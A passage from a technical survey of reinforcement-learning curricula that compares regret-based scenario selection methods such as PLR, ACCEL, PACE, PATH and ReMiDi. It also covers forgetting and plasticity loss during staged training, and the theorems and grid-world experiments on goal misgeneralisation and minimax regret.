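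In the half-solved maze from the example, R_max is 1 and an accurate network would predict about 0.5, so MaxMC gives the correct regret of about 0.5. But if the network predicts only 0.6 for the mastered maze, MaxMC estimates a regret of 0.4 when the true regret is 0. In the maze whose route the policy has never found, the true regret is 1, but R_max is 0, so the estimate is at most 0 unless the network predicts a negative return.

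### ACCEL

The more features a scenario has, the less likely a random generator is to produce one that is just hard enough. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces ACCEL, which makes new scenarios by editing old ones. ACCEL starts with empty rooms. After the policy trains on a maze from the buffer, ACCEL makes a few random changes to the maze, such as adding or removing walls or moving the exit. The policy then attempts the edited maze without learning from it, and ACCEL keeps the maze if its estimated regret is high. The idea of editing scenarios comes from evolutionary methods such as POET, but ACCEL trains one general policy instead of a population of specialists.

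Editing works well only if similar scenarios have similar regret. This is plausible for most small changes to a maze, but adding a single wall can block the only route. ACCEL can tolerate such failures because it scores each edited maze before training on it.

Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues also tested whether starting with simple scenarios matters in ACCEL, by comparing PLR, PLR with editing, and full ACCEL. Editing improved results both in mazes and for a simulated two-legged walker, while starting simple mattered more for the walker. This fits evidence from other robots that a policy facing very hard terrain from the start may never learn to walk. With eight terrain features varying, ACCEL reached nearly 75% of the best possible score on the walker's tests, almost three times PLR's result. Many of the methods that started with the full range of terrain may have produced policies that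 avoided falling by hardly moving.

### How well the estimates track regret

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested how useful the two usual regret estimates are for choosing scenarios. They took a policy trained with PLR in JaxNav, a navigation simulator in which a robot senses obstacles with a laser scanner. They collected 2,500 maps, spread evenly over the policy's success rates from 0 to 100%, and calculated both estimates for each map.

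MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with the success rate, so it tended to favour maps that the policy could already solve. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that mastered maps often scored as high as useful ones. Rutherford and colleagues suspect the cause is the network that predicts returns. The robot sees only a small part of the map, so the network often can't estimate how close the robot is to the goal.

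*Sampling for learnability* measures the policy's success rate, p, on each scenario directly. By default, every 50 training iterations, it runs the current policy on 5,000 random scenarios and keeps the 1,000 with the highest p(1−p). Each training batch then contains 256 scenarios, half from this set and half new random ones. In the score, p is how often the policy has a success to learn from, and 1−p is how much it could still improve. The method needs many extra rollouts, which add little time in a fast simulator but would add a lot in a slow one.

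Rutherford and colleagues also tested a close approximation of true regret by using only solvable maps and scoring each by 1−p. This worked about as well as learnability, which suggests that the problem is how regret is usually estimated, not regret itself. When they included unsolvable maps, the same score worked poorly because it ranked those maps highest.

### Three methods from 2026

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) identifies another weakness in the usual estimates. Positive value loss counts only results that are better than predicted, but hard scenarios usually go worse than predicted. The paper's estimate, *maximised negative advantage*, compares the return the policy got with the value of the most promising point it reached. Suppose a policy predicts a return of 0.3 at the start of a maze, raises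 its prediction to 0.8 after finding a key, and then fails. It could reach a position worth 0.8, so if the predictions are accurate, its regret is at least 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The full estimate averages many such comparisons over the whole rollout. With γ and λ both equal to 1, positive value loss would give this rollout 0, because every prediction was too high.

A network that overestimates returns could give a high score to an unsolvable maze, so the program sets the score to 0 if the policy has never solved the maze. This also sets the score to 0 for solvable mazes that the policy has not yet solved. The new estimate is therefore better at ranking scenarios the policy can occasionally solve than at finding those slightly too hard for it.

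Mead and colleagues tested the new estimate in mazes where a locked door sometimes blocks the only route and the policy must first fetch a key. Random generation rarely produces such a maze. PLR did very badly with the old estimates, but with the new one it was the best of the methods that don't train a designer network. Learnability sampling also did poorly. Mead and colleagues suggest that the final outcome of a rollout may not be enough to identify useful scenarios here. For example, a maze that the policy solves half the time gets the maximum learnability whether or not the key is needed. Their designer network, which builds each maze as the policy explores it, did best, and its lead grew in larger mazes. Training with it took about four times as long as with PLR or ACCEL.

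PACE, from Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, replaces regret with the size of the change that a scenario causes in the policy's weights. The program makes a trial update on one scenario, records how far the weights θ move, and discards the update. The score is

S = (1/α) ‖θ_new − θ_old‖²

where α is the step size. To see why this might measure progress, suppose that the update follows the gradient g of the return exactly, so the weights move by αg. For a small step, the return rises by about g · αg = α‖g‖², which is the same as S. If the gradient has a length of 2 and α is 0.01, the weights move by 0.02 and the expected improvement is 0.0004/0.01 = 0.04.

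Real updates follow a noisy estimate of the gradient, and Yuan and colleagues present the derivation only as motivation. The noise could matter in scenarios where success depends on luck. Random rewards push the weights in different directions from one rollout to the next, and the squared distance counts these movements as progress even if they cancel out. The score also measures improvement only in the scenario just practised, as does the estimate that Gu and colleagues used for language models.

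The third method, PATH, comes from *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* and uses a preset order again, but with many branches. For mazes, each path starts with an empty room and adds one to five walls at a time, up to 60. The program follows many paths at once. When the policy's average return in a maze reaches a threshold, the program moves to the next maze on that path. If the policy doesn't reach it after a set number of visits, the program abandons the path, which also removes mazes that have become unsolvable. After enough paths have ended, PATH is supposed to enter a second phase that chooses scenarios by positive value loss.

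On the mazes, however, PATH never reached the second phase, so its results there come from ordinary competence gates on many random paths, not from regret. On the two-legged walker, PATH switched to the second phase after 8,000 updates and solved 11% of 1,000 random terrains, compared with 4% for ACCEL, 2% for PLR and 1% for domain randomisation. In a walker test with gaps in the ground, the walker learned faster at first with the random phase but then stopped improving, whereas with the regret phase alone it started slowly and eventually did better. Regret was therefore useful on the walker after the easy early improvements had been made.

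### Results on held-out mazes

Researchers have tested most of these methods in a similar way. They train policies on small mazes and then run them, without further training, on mazes that people designed or a different generator produced. The test mazes have long corridors and dead ends, which randomly placed walls rarely form, so they are out of distribution in structure and sometimes also in size.

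| Source | Test mazes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dennis and colleagues | "Labyrinth", designed by hand | PAIRED 40%, lowest return 10%, domain randomisation 0% |
| Dennis and colleagues | "Maze", designed by hand | PAIRED 18%, both others 0% |
| Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues | Generated, 51 × 51 tiles | ACCEL 53%, PLR 25%, all others failed |
| *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* | Ten designed by hand | PATH 98%, ACCEL and PLR about 80% |
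| *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* | 1,000 random layouts | PATH 99.4%, PLR 97.7%, ACCEL 97.6%, domain randomisation 95.0% |
| Yuan and colleagues | Twelve designed by hand | PACE 96.4%, PLR 80.8% (middle half of results) |
| Yuan and colleagues | Generated, 51 × 51 tiles | PACE 72.3%, all others lower |

Dennis and colleagues' figures come from five training runs with ten attempts each, and are strong evidence that PAIRED beat random mazes at the time. PLR, which filters randomly generated scenarios, soon overtook it. Jiang and colleagues found that PLR did better with fewer than 250 million training steps than PAIRED, which trains a network to design scenarios, did with 3 billion.

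The large mazes are the clearest case of generalisation, because the policies had trained only on much smaller ones. The successful ACCEL policies approximately followed the left-hand rule of keeping to the wall on one side, which solves any maze whose walls are all connected. A policy that learns this rule can handle a much larger maze without remembering more of it.

The rankings are less reliable than the individual scores make them appear. ACCEL clearly beat PLR in its own paper, but *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* found similar averages for the two, and PLR did better in Yuan and colleagues' tests. The papers used different training budgets, maze generators, test sets and summary measures. Yuan and colleagues' 96.4% for PACE leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results. PACE's average shortfall from a perfect score was 17.2%, so its plain average was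 about 83%, compared with about 70% for the strongest older method. Its advantage was less clear in Craftax, a more complex survival game, where it scored 0.694 against 0.618 for robust PLR, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. Neither Yuan and colleagues' paper nor the PATH paper compared its method with learnability sampling.

Rutherford and colleagues object to hand-designed tests because the choice of mazes is arbitrary. They generated 10,000 random solvable scenarios, ran each policy ten times on every one, and then reran it on the scenarios where it did worst, so that bad luck in the first runs wouldn't count against it. On standard mazes, most methods scored similarly on the hand-designed test, but learnability sampling did significantly better on the worst cases. Two policies can therefore do equally well on a dozen well-known mazes even though one has more weaknesses.

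### Where domain randomisation does as well

In several of these experiments, random scenarios did about as well as carefully chosen ones. When Dennis and colleagues varied only the number of walls, policies trained with domain randomisation transferred well. The 95% success rate on random layouts in the table leaves little room for improvement. On single-robot JaxNav, Rutherford and colleagues found that all methods had similar average success rates over the full range of maps and differed only on the hardest ones. If the test resembles the random training scenarios and average performance is what matters, there may be little reason to use a more complicated method.

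Random scenarios can also be enough when the policy gets frequent rewards. In Jiang and colleagues' car-racing game, the driver earns rewards all along the track, so the policy can learn even from a badly driven lap. Domain randomisation produced moderately good drivers and outperformed PAIRED, even when PAIRED had a replay buffer, though PLR beat both.

In the four-robot version of JaxNav, learnability sampling did better than domain randomisation, but none of the regret methods did. Choosing scenarios by a poor estimate may therefore be no better than choosing them at random. Robust PLR also needs about twice as many rollout steps as domain randomisation for the same number of policy updates.

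### When the remaining regret cannot be reduced

Selecting scenarios by regret can fail even when regret is measured perfectly. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes a T-shaped maze in which the exit is on the left or the right and the policy can't see which. The reward is 1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one. A policy that has to guess gets 0 on average, while one that knew where the exit was would get 1, so the regret is 1, and training can't reduce it for both versions of the maze. If ordinary mazes have a regret of at most 0.9, a program that always selects the highest regret will keep choosing T-mazes, and the policy will stop improving on the ordinary ones.

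The effect is stronger in a game with 64 levers, one of which is correct. The policy can sometimes see which one, and when it can't, the rewards are ten times as large. A policy that guesses when the answer is hidden earns an average of 10 × (1/64 − 63/64), or about −9.7, while the best possible return is 10, so its regret is about 19.7. When the answer is visible, regret is at most 2, so training concentrates almost entirely on the cases where the answer is hidden. PLR with perfect regret produced a policy that chose more or less at random even when it could see the answer.

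Their remedy, ReMiDi, trains in rounds. The first round works like ordinary regret-based training. Each later round excludes scenarios that the policy can't tell apart from those in earlier rounds, and trains on the scenarios with the highest regret among the rest. ReMiDi updates the policy only in situations that the policy can distinguish from the earlier ones, to preserve what it has already learned. With the levers, the policy learned to choose correctly whenever it could see the answer. On a simulated four-legged robot that could be trained either to walk or to guess an arbitrary action, ReMiDi averaged a walking return of 257, compared with −50 for robust PLR.

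ReMiDi requires checking whether a sequence of observations could have occurred in an earlier scenario. The researchers could calculate this in their experiments, but it would be difficult in most real tasks. They also designed the experiments to cause stalling. They acknowledge that it had rarely mattered in earlier benchmarks, partly because the usual estimates of regret are too inaccurate to find the scenarios where true regret is highest. Better estimates could therefore make stalling more common.

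Learnability avoids the problem only in some cases. Guessing among 64 levers succeeds 1.6% of the time, which gives a learnability of 0.015. Scenarios with a visible answer would score higher as soon as the policy began to learn them. But guessing in the T-maze succeeds half the time, which gives the maximum learnability of 0.25 even though there is nothing to learn.

### When training distorts the odds

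When a policy can't observe a condition, it sometimes has to know how likely that condition is. Suppose a robot can take a shortcut that is blocked on 10% of days, but can't see whether the shortcut is blocked until it's too late. The shortcut earns 1 if open and 0 if blocked, while the long way always earns 0.7. The shortcut earns 0.9 on average, so the robot should take it every time.

Training on high-regret scenarios leads to a different policy. If the robot always takes the shortcut, its regret is 0 on open days and 0.7 on blocked days, so the program shows it more blocked days. If it always takes the long way, its regret is 0.3 on open days and 0 on blocked days, so the program shows it more open days. These adjustments balance when the shortcut is blocked in 30% of training scenarios, three times the real rate, and the robot takes it 30% of the time. Its worst-case regret is only 0.21,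 but in the real world it earns 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.76 on average, instead of the 0.9 it would earn by always taking the shortcut.

The distortion does harm only when a hidden fact affects the best decision. If the robot could see in advance whether the shortcut was open, it could learn the right choice for each case separately. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* proposes a remedy called SAMPLR. As Beukman and colleagues describe it, the program still chooses which scenarios to practise, but it trains the policy on fictitious outcomes in which the hidden facts occur at their true frequencies. In the example, the program could keep choosing difficult routes, but the policy would learn from outcomes in which the shortcut was blocked only 10% of the time.

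SAMPLR requires the designer to know the true frequencies or have a good estimate of them. It also assumes that the program's choices cover everything that can happen in the real world. Beukman and colleagues point out that this assumption fails if training has stalled on a few scenarios with irreducible regret. A designer who knows the true frequencies could instead draw scenarios at those frequencies. This form of domain randomisation doesn't distort the odds, but it gives the policy little practice with rare events.

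## Keeping earlier skills while scenarios are added

A policy uses the same weights in every scenario, so an update that improves performance in a new scenario can worsen it in old ones, which is called forgetting. Staged expansion is prone to forgetting because the competence gate usually tests only the newest scenarios, and many versions stop training on the oldest.

### Why new training damages old skills

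Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, approximate how one training step on example u changes a language model's log probability of the right output in another example, o:

Δ(o, u) ≈ η ⟨∇ log π(o), ∇ log π(u)⟩

Here η is the step size, and the angle brackets mean that the two gradients are multiplied weight by weight and the results added up. Suppose a model has only two weights, and the gradient is (2, 1) for the old example and (−1, 1) for the new one. The sum is −2 + 1 = −1, so with a step size of 0.01, the log probability of the old answer falls by 0.01. One such step has little effect, but if the gradients stayed the same for 100 steps, the probability of the old answer would fall from 90% to 33%.

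Ren and colleagues call this slow kind of damage *erosion*. In one example, a model trained on mathematics problems with written-out solutions gradually becomes less likely to answer a multiple-choice question with a letter. In a *collision*, by contrast, a few updates strongly contradict something the model confidently predicts. Leaving out the most extreme updates reduced collisions but had little effect on erosion. Using a different answer format for the new training protected the old behaviour better.

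Reinforcement learning interferes less with earlier skills than training on supplied answers does, because the policy learns from outputs it already produces. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic in *Retaining by Doing*, and found less forgetting with reinforcement learning. However, a problem that the policy always solves gives no gradient under GRPO. If updates on other problems slowly weaken the skill needed to solve it, training on that problem can correct the damage only after the policy starts to fail and the program happens to draw the problem again.

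### Loss of plasticity

A network can also become slower to learn anything new, which is called loss of plasticity. Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated this from forgetting by having an agent cycle through five Atari games, with 20 million frames on each visit. An agent that forgot everything between visits but could still learn normally would match its first-visit score on every return. Their agent usually learned more slowly on each return and ended with a lower score, so forgetting alone can't explain the decline.

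Language models, at least small ones, also lose plasticity. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models on eight languages in rotation. After each cycle, they measured how quickly a copy of the model learned Vietnamese, which was not in the rotation. A model with 5 million parameters got worse at learning Vietnamese after the first cycle, while one with 83 million got worse only after the seventh, or 280 billion tokens. A few hundred steps of reinforcement learning on a large model is a much shorter run, so forgetting is probably the more pressing problem there.

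Forgetting and loss of plasticity (a reduced ability to learn) can both stop a policy from passing a gate, but they need different remedies. More practice on old scenarios can restore a forgotten skill, but not the ability to learn. One way to check for loss of plasticity is to train a fresh network on the same scenarios. If it passes where the old network has stalled, the difficulty of the scenarios alone does not explain the stall.

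### The cost of keeping everything

The safest way to prevent forgetting is to keep every old scenario in training. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) does this for a coding model, starting with 1,200 problems and adding 500 harder ones every 100 steps. OpenAI's automatic domain randomisation likewise keeps the earlier range of simulation settings in training as it widens the limits.

The drawback is that the newest scenarios get a shrinking share of practice. At the tenth stage, a program that samples uniformly from all ten gives each stage 10% of the rollouts. Suppose the policy needs 1,000 rollouts on a new stage to pass its gate, and practice on older stages doesn't reduce that number. The tenth stage then takes 10,000 rollouts, and all ten together take 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 55,000. Training on one stage at a time would take 10,000 in total.

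Besides uniform sampling, another way to keep old scenarios is to always give the newest stage half of the rollouts. Each stage after the first then takes 2,000 rollouts, and the total falls to 19,000. At the tenth stage, each of the nine older stages still receives about 5.6% of the rollouts.

### When old scenarios can be dropped

Dropping old scenarios avoids this problem. RLVE drops them using a sliding window of difficulty levels, and *Question Begets Question* (2026) removes a mathematics problem once the model solves it in all 16 attempts. This is safe if solving a harder scenario requires the easier skill, because practising the harder scenario then maintains the easier skill too. For example, a model can't reliably add ten-digit numbers if it has forgotten how to add single digits.

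A scenario can be harder without meeting this condition. In *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?*, Raghu, Irpan and colleagues (2018) studied a game in which an attacker divides pieces into two groups and a defender destroys one of them. The surviving pieces move up a level, and the attacker wins if any piece reaches the top. Defenders trained on starting positions that left them less room for error played better at other settings. But defenders trained against a perfect attacker did significantly worse against a weaker one.

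This is probably because a perfect attacker makes the two groups almost equally dangerous, so the defender gets little practice with choices where one group is much more dangerous than the other. Some trained defenders even destroyed an empty group and let the only piece on the board advance. Training against a stronger opponent therefore does not necessarily develop all the skills needed against a weaker one.

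Forgetting also occurred in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto goal squares, even though the harder task seems to include the easier one. In *Solving Hard AI Planning Instances Using Curriculum-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Feng, Gomes and Selman (2020) trained a network to guide a search for solutions to a 16-box puzzle, starting with random selections of two of its boxes. They added a box when the success rate had not improved for five iterations, and trained only on data from the current iteration.

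The researchers saved the network when it first reached 95% success at each number of boxes, then tested every saved network on 500 puzzles for each number of boxes from 2 to 16. As training moved on to more boxes, success with few boxes gradually fell. Skill did carry over to harder puzzles, since the network saved at 13 boxes could already solve the full puzzle.

Learning to move 16 boxes may not preserve the ability to move two, because all 16 boxes stay on the board throughout the full puzzle and the network never trains on a nearly empty board. Feng and colleagues also found that the final network's predictions on eight-box positions were less accurate than those of the network saved when training had reached eight boxes. Dropping earlier scenarios is therefore safe only if later training also covers situations that require the old skill.

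### Bringing old scenarios back

A compromise is to stop practising a scenario but bring it back when performance on it falls. Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, gave an early demonstration in the game Minecraft, where an agent had to collect any of 107 items on request. For each item, the program kept a recent success rate, p_fast, and a slower-moving one, p_slow. It then compared two measures of learning progress:

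gains only: max(0, p_fast − p_slow)

both directions: |p_fast − p_slow|

If the agent's success rate at collecting coal falls from 60% to 40%, the first measure is 0 and the second is 0.2. The program gave about 90% of the practice to the 20% of items with the most measured progress, with extra weight on items the agent rarely obtained. An item the agent was forgetting could therefore return to training under the second measure.

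When the program counted only gains, the agent went through cycles of forgetting. Training to collect saplings, for example, kept it on the surface, where it also improved at collecting other items. The program then chose more surface items, and the agent forgot how to find things underground. After 1,000 to 2,000 updates, the program detected progress underground again and the skills came back quickly, which suggests that much of the knowledge was still in the network.

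Tracking changes in both directions prevented these cycles. The agent learned to collect 82 items at least 5% of the time, compared with 79 when the program counted only gains. The researchers plotted one run of each and reported little variation between runs. The three-item difference is small, and the main benefit was greater stability. Uniform sampling, with the same bonus for exploring, reached only about 70 items. It kept every task in training, but much of the practice was on items that the agent had already mastered or could not yet learn to obtain.

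More recently, *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to language models. When a model was rechecked on problems it had once solved in every attempt, it failed at least one attempt in 269 of 1,275 checks (21%). This figure probably overstates forgetting. With eight attempts per check, the paper's usual number, a model with a constant 97% success rate would fail at least one attempt in 22% of checks.

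In a second, more convincing experiment, the researchers started from the same saved model and reviewed mastered problems either immediately or after 5, 10, 20 or 40 training steps. The longer they waited, the further performance on the unreviewed problems fell behind.

The ReMind method fills 10% of every fifth batch with previously mastered problems, so reviews make up about 2% of training. A problem leaves the review queue if the model still solves it every time and goes to the back of the queue otherwise. Average accuracy across eight image-and-text benchmarks was 64.1% with ReMind and 60.3% with ordinary GRPO. Raising the share of reviews to 4% or 10% gave no further improvement. The experiments used a fixed dataset without stages, but the result suggests that retaining earlier skills can take far less than the 90% of rollouts that uniform sampling gives to old stages in the ten-stage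 example.

Reviews can also be too rare to help. *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* (Fatemi, 2026) retested one solved problem every ten steps, so a 250-step run could review only about 25 solved problems. The experiment did not measure whether these reviews prevented forgetting.

Retraining on a single old problem can make a model forget others. In *ReSI-Math* (2026), which trains on one problem at a time, retraining on an old problem raised the model's success on it from 11 of 16 attempts to 16 of 16. But success on a group of related problems that the model had mastered fell from 64 of 64 to 23 of 64. Mixing old problems into a varied batch should reduce this risk, because the other problems in the batch also influence the update.

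### Forgetting in mathematical curricula

The most direct recent study of forgetting in easy-to-hard training is *Towards Eliminating Catastrophic Forgetting in the Curriculum Learning of Math Reasoning Tasks* (September 2026). Yang, Wu and colleagues trained three language models on three sets of mathematics problems, each divided into four or five levels of difficulty. The models went through the levels in a fixed order, without a competence gate, and ordinary training dropped each level before starting the next.

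Their measure compares a model's accuracy on each level just after training on that level with its accuracy on the same level at the end of all training. Suppose a model scores 90%, 70% and 50% on three levels just after learning each one, but finishes with 87%, 68% and 50%. The average has fallen from 70% to 68.3%, a relative loss of 2.4%. The table gives this loss as a percentage, averaged over four runs. A negative value means later training improved performance on earlier levels.

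| Model and problems | Ordinary curriculum | Replay of previous level | IV-EWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, GSM8K | 1.06 | 1.53 | −1.03 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, MATH | 2.38 | 4.96 | −0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, cn_k12 | 1.46 | 1.37 | −0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 0.62 | 0.91 | −0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 1.14 | 1.41 | −0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, cn_k12 | 1.57 | 0.64 | −1.13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GSM8K | 0.47 | 0.67 | −0.28 |
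| Llama 3.2 3B, MATH | 1.83 | 2.93 | −0.07 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, cn_k12 | 1.47 | 2.21 | −1.41 |

Ordinary training caused some forgetting in all nine cases, but never more than 2.4%. Some of the smaller losses could be noise, though losses in all nine cases would be unlikely by chance. In one example, a Llama model first solved an easy problem by reasoning. After training on the harder levels, which contained more problems with the answer 2, it skipped the reasoning and wrongly answered 2.

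Replaying 100 problems from the previous level made forgetting worse in seven of the nine cases. It also does nothing to preserve skills from levels before that one. In a separate experiment with the smaller Qwen model, replaying problems from all earlier levels reduced forgetting on all three datasets, compared with replaying only the previous level. On GSM8K, forgetting fell from 0.88% to 0.42%.

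The paper's remedy, IV-EWC, builds on an older method called elastic weight consolidation, which discourages changes to weights that matter for earlier problems. While training on a new level, it minimises

new loss + λ Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²

where θᵢ,old is the value of weight i after the previous level, and Fᵢ estimates how strongly the model's predictions on earlier problems depend on that weight. Changing an important weight therefore adds a large penalty, while an unimportant one can move freely. IV-EWC calculates Fᵢ from earlier problems that it estimates to be especially influential, adding 100 after each level. It also reduces λ as training advances, so that the penalty doesn't prevent the model from learning the hardest problems.

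A penalty that is too strong can hold back the new skill. Suppose a model has one weight, θ, with a loss of θ²/2 on easy problems and 3(θ − 4)²/2 on hard ones. Training only on the hard problems moves θ to 4, where their loss is 0 and the easy loss is 8. Adding the easy loss as a penalty stops θ at 3, where the easy loss is 4.5 and the hard loss is 1.5. Yang and colleagues prove that some forgetting is unavoidable in simplified cases like this, where each level has a different best value. Large networks may have many settings that work well for both levels, so a penalty need not always hold back the new skill.

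IV-EWC eliminated average forgetting in all nine cases and changed final accuracy on the whole test set by between −0.2 and +2.7 percentage points. The gain was largest for the smaller Qwen model on MATH. The models were trained on one level at a time, so these results don't show how much IV-EWC would add to a method that already mixes in old levels.

### Testing old scenarios as well as harder ones

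Researchers often test generalisation on scenarios harder than any in training, but these tests can't show whether the policy has lost easier skills. In a test of large puzzles alone, the later Sokoban networks would look broadly capable, even though they were increasingly weak on small ones. Success on harder scenarios supports the claim that a policy generalises to greater difficulty. Easy scenarios that have been dropped from training are also outside the current training distribution, so a claim of broad OOD generalisation needs tests on them too.

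An average over all stages can hide a weakness in one of them, as it can at a competence gate. Losses can also cancel out gains within a single test set. In one of Qin and colleagues' ordinary GRPO runs, validation accuracy levelled off after about 100 steps, but the number of problems the model had once solved and now got wrong kept rising. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning can raise average accuracy while making correct solutions to some problems less likely.

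A better test is to set aside scenarios from every stage and compare the policy's score on them just after that stage with its score at the end. With ten stages and 200 rollouts per stage, the final test takes 2,000 rollouts. Evaluations should report the results for each stage alongside those for harder and unfamiliar scenarios, because a policy may improve at one end of the range while getting worse at the other.

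## When skill carries over but the goal does not

Suppose a simulated mouse is rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. In nearly all of its training mazes the cheese is in the top-left corner, so a policy that heads for the corner earns almost as much reward as one that looks for the cheese. In a new maze with the cheese elsewhere, the corner-seeking policy still finds its way to the corner, but misses the cheese. This is called goal misgeneralisation, and it differs from an ordinary failure to generalise, in which the mouse would get lost or stand still.

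*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to work out which kinds of training rule out such a policy. "Go to the corner" is a *proxy goal*. In an ordinary scenario, every policy that is ideal for the proxy is also ideal for the intended goal. In a *telling scenario* (a "distinguishing level" in the paper), some policy that is ideal for the proxy falls short of the best possible return on the intended goal by more than an amount C. A maze with cheese in the corner is ordinary, and most mazes with cheese elsewhere are telling.

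### Two theorems about rare scenarios

Training never finds a perfect policy, so both theorems allow a tolerance ε. Returns lie between 0 and 1. Telling scenarios make up a share α of the training distribution and a larger share β of the scenarios the policy encounters after training.

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy with a high average return on a fixed training distribution. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if

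α ≤ ε

then some policy is within ε of the best average return in training, yet pursues the proxy goal perfectly after training and falls more than βC short of the best return on the intended goal. The proof is short. A proxy-seeking policy loses nothing in ordinary scenarios and at most 1 in each telling scenario, so its average loss in training is at most α.

Suppose that 1% of training mazes are telling and the tolerance is 2%. A policy that always finds the cheese averages 1. A corner-seeking policy that never reaches the cheese by accident scores 1 in 99% of mazes and 0 in the rest, so it averages 0.99, which is within the tolerance. If half of the mazes after training are telling, its average falls to 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.5%, the corner-seeking policy would not be acceptable, because an acceptable policy could fail in at most half of the telling training mazes. The theorem shows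 that an acceptable policy with the wrong goal exists, but not that training will produce it.

The other theorem concerns *minimax regret* training, which aims to minimise the policy's largest regret in any scenario. A policy that can see the whole scenario could in principle act ideally in each one, so the minimum is 0. If a policy's largest regret is within ε of that minimum, its regret is at most ε in every scenario. Its average return is therefore within ε of the best on every distribution over the same scenarios, however rarely training included the ones that reveal a wrong goal.

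In the example, the corner-seeking policy has a regret of 1 in every telling maze, 50 times the tolerance. A program that selects scenarios by regret would keep choosing mazes with the cheese away from the corner until the policy learned to go to the cheese.

The guarantee is weaker when the policy cannot observe all the relevant information. If hidden information in some mazes keeps any policy from getting its regret below 0.5, a policy can ignore the cheese in half of its attempts at a maze that distinguishes cheese-seeking from other goals without raising its worst-case regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the training in rounds that Beukman and colleagues proposed could address this.

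### Passing every gate with the wrong goal

The same reasoning applies to competence gates, although the theorems do not cover them. If the cheese stays in the corner while the mazes grow, the gates cannot detect that a policy has learned the wrong goal, as with the exit beside the red door. A policy that reaches the corner 95% of the time scores 95% whether it seeks the cheese or the corner, so both kinds of policy are equally likely to pass a 90% gate at every stage.

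Adding a few telling mazes to the gate may not help. If 1% of the test mazes are telling, the corner-seeking policy's expected score falls only to 94%. The score would drop below 90% only if telling mazes made up more than about 5% of the test, or more than 10% for a policy that never got lost. At a 1% share, a test of 200 random mazes also has a 13% chance of containing no telling mazes.

A separate gate consisting only of mazes with the cheese away from the corner would stop this policy, but to build it the designer must already suspect that the policy might learn to go to the corner. Selection by regret is attractive because it doesn't require a list of possible proxies. It only requires detecting that the policy is doing much worse in some scenario than it could.

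### Three grid-world experiments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three simulated worlds on 13 × 13 grids. In each world, they varied the share of telling scenarios in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and then tested the policies on 256 telling scenarios.

| World | Ordinary scenarios | Telling scenarios | Share that domain randomisation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
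| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish in the same place | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Collecting every key is a good strategy when keys are scarce. But when there are ten keys and only three chests, a policy that values keys for their own sake wastes time on long detours.

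Below the shares in the table, policies trained with domain randomisation did well in ordinary scenarios but badly in telling ones, where they went to the corner or the dish, or collected unneeded keys. They had therefore kept their skill but learned the wrong goal. In an earlier experiment by Langosco and colleagues, a 2% share was enough to prevent the problem in a modified version of the video game CoinRun, so the threshold depends on the task.

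Robustness at small shares also depends on how conspicuous the proxy is. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers gave the network six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's, to encourage it to learn about the dish. With one copy of each, even domain randomisation was fairly robust at small shares. A figure such as 1% or 10% is therefore specific to one task and one way of presenting it to the network.

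The regret-based methods, prioritized level replay and ACCEL, needed far fewer telling scenarios. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them learned the intended goal when 1% of scenarios were telling, while domain randomisation failed at that share. With an exact calculation of regret, ACCEL was highly robust in all three worlds at every share above zero, down to one telling scenario in 100,000. It repeatedly made altered copies of the few telling scenarios it came across, so they soon became common in training.

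The regret-based methods took about twice as long to train as domain randomisation, but training domain randomisation for longer did not close the gap. In Cheese on a Dish, at a share of 0.1%, it slowly learned the intended goal when training continued past the usual 200 million steps. At lower shares, it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million.

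Some policies learned goals that were right in most places but wrong in a few. One test used 122 versions of a single maze that differed only in where the cheese was. Policies succeeded at more positions when trained with better methods or with a larger share of scenarios that distinguish the intended goal from other goals, but some still failed at isolated positions. An average over random cheese positions could easily hide these failures.

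### A poor estimate of regret

In most tasks, nobody can calculate the best possible return. Even in the small Keys and Chests world, calculating it exactly meant comparing 21,600 orders in which the mouse might collect things. The researchers therefore also tested a practical estimate, which subtracts the policy's latest average return in a scenario from the highest return it has achieved there.

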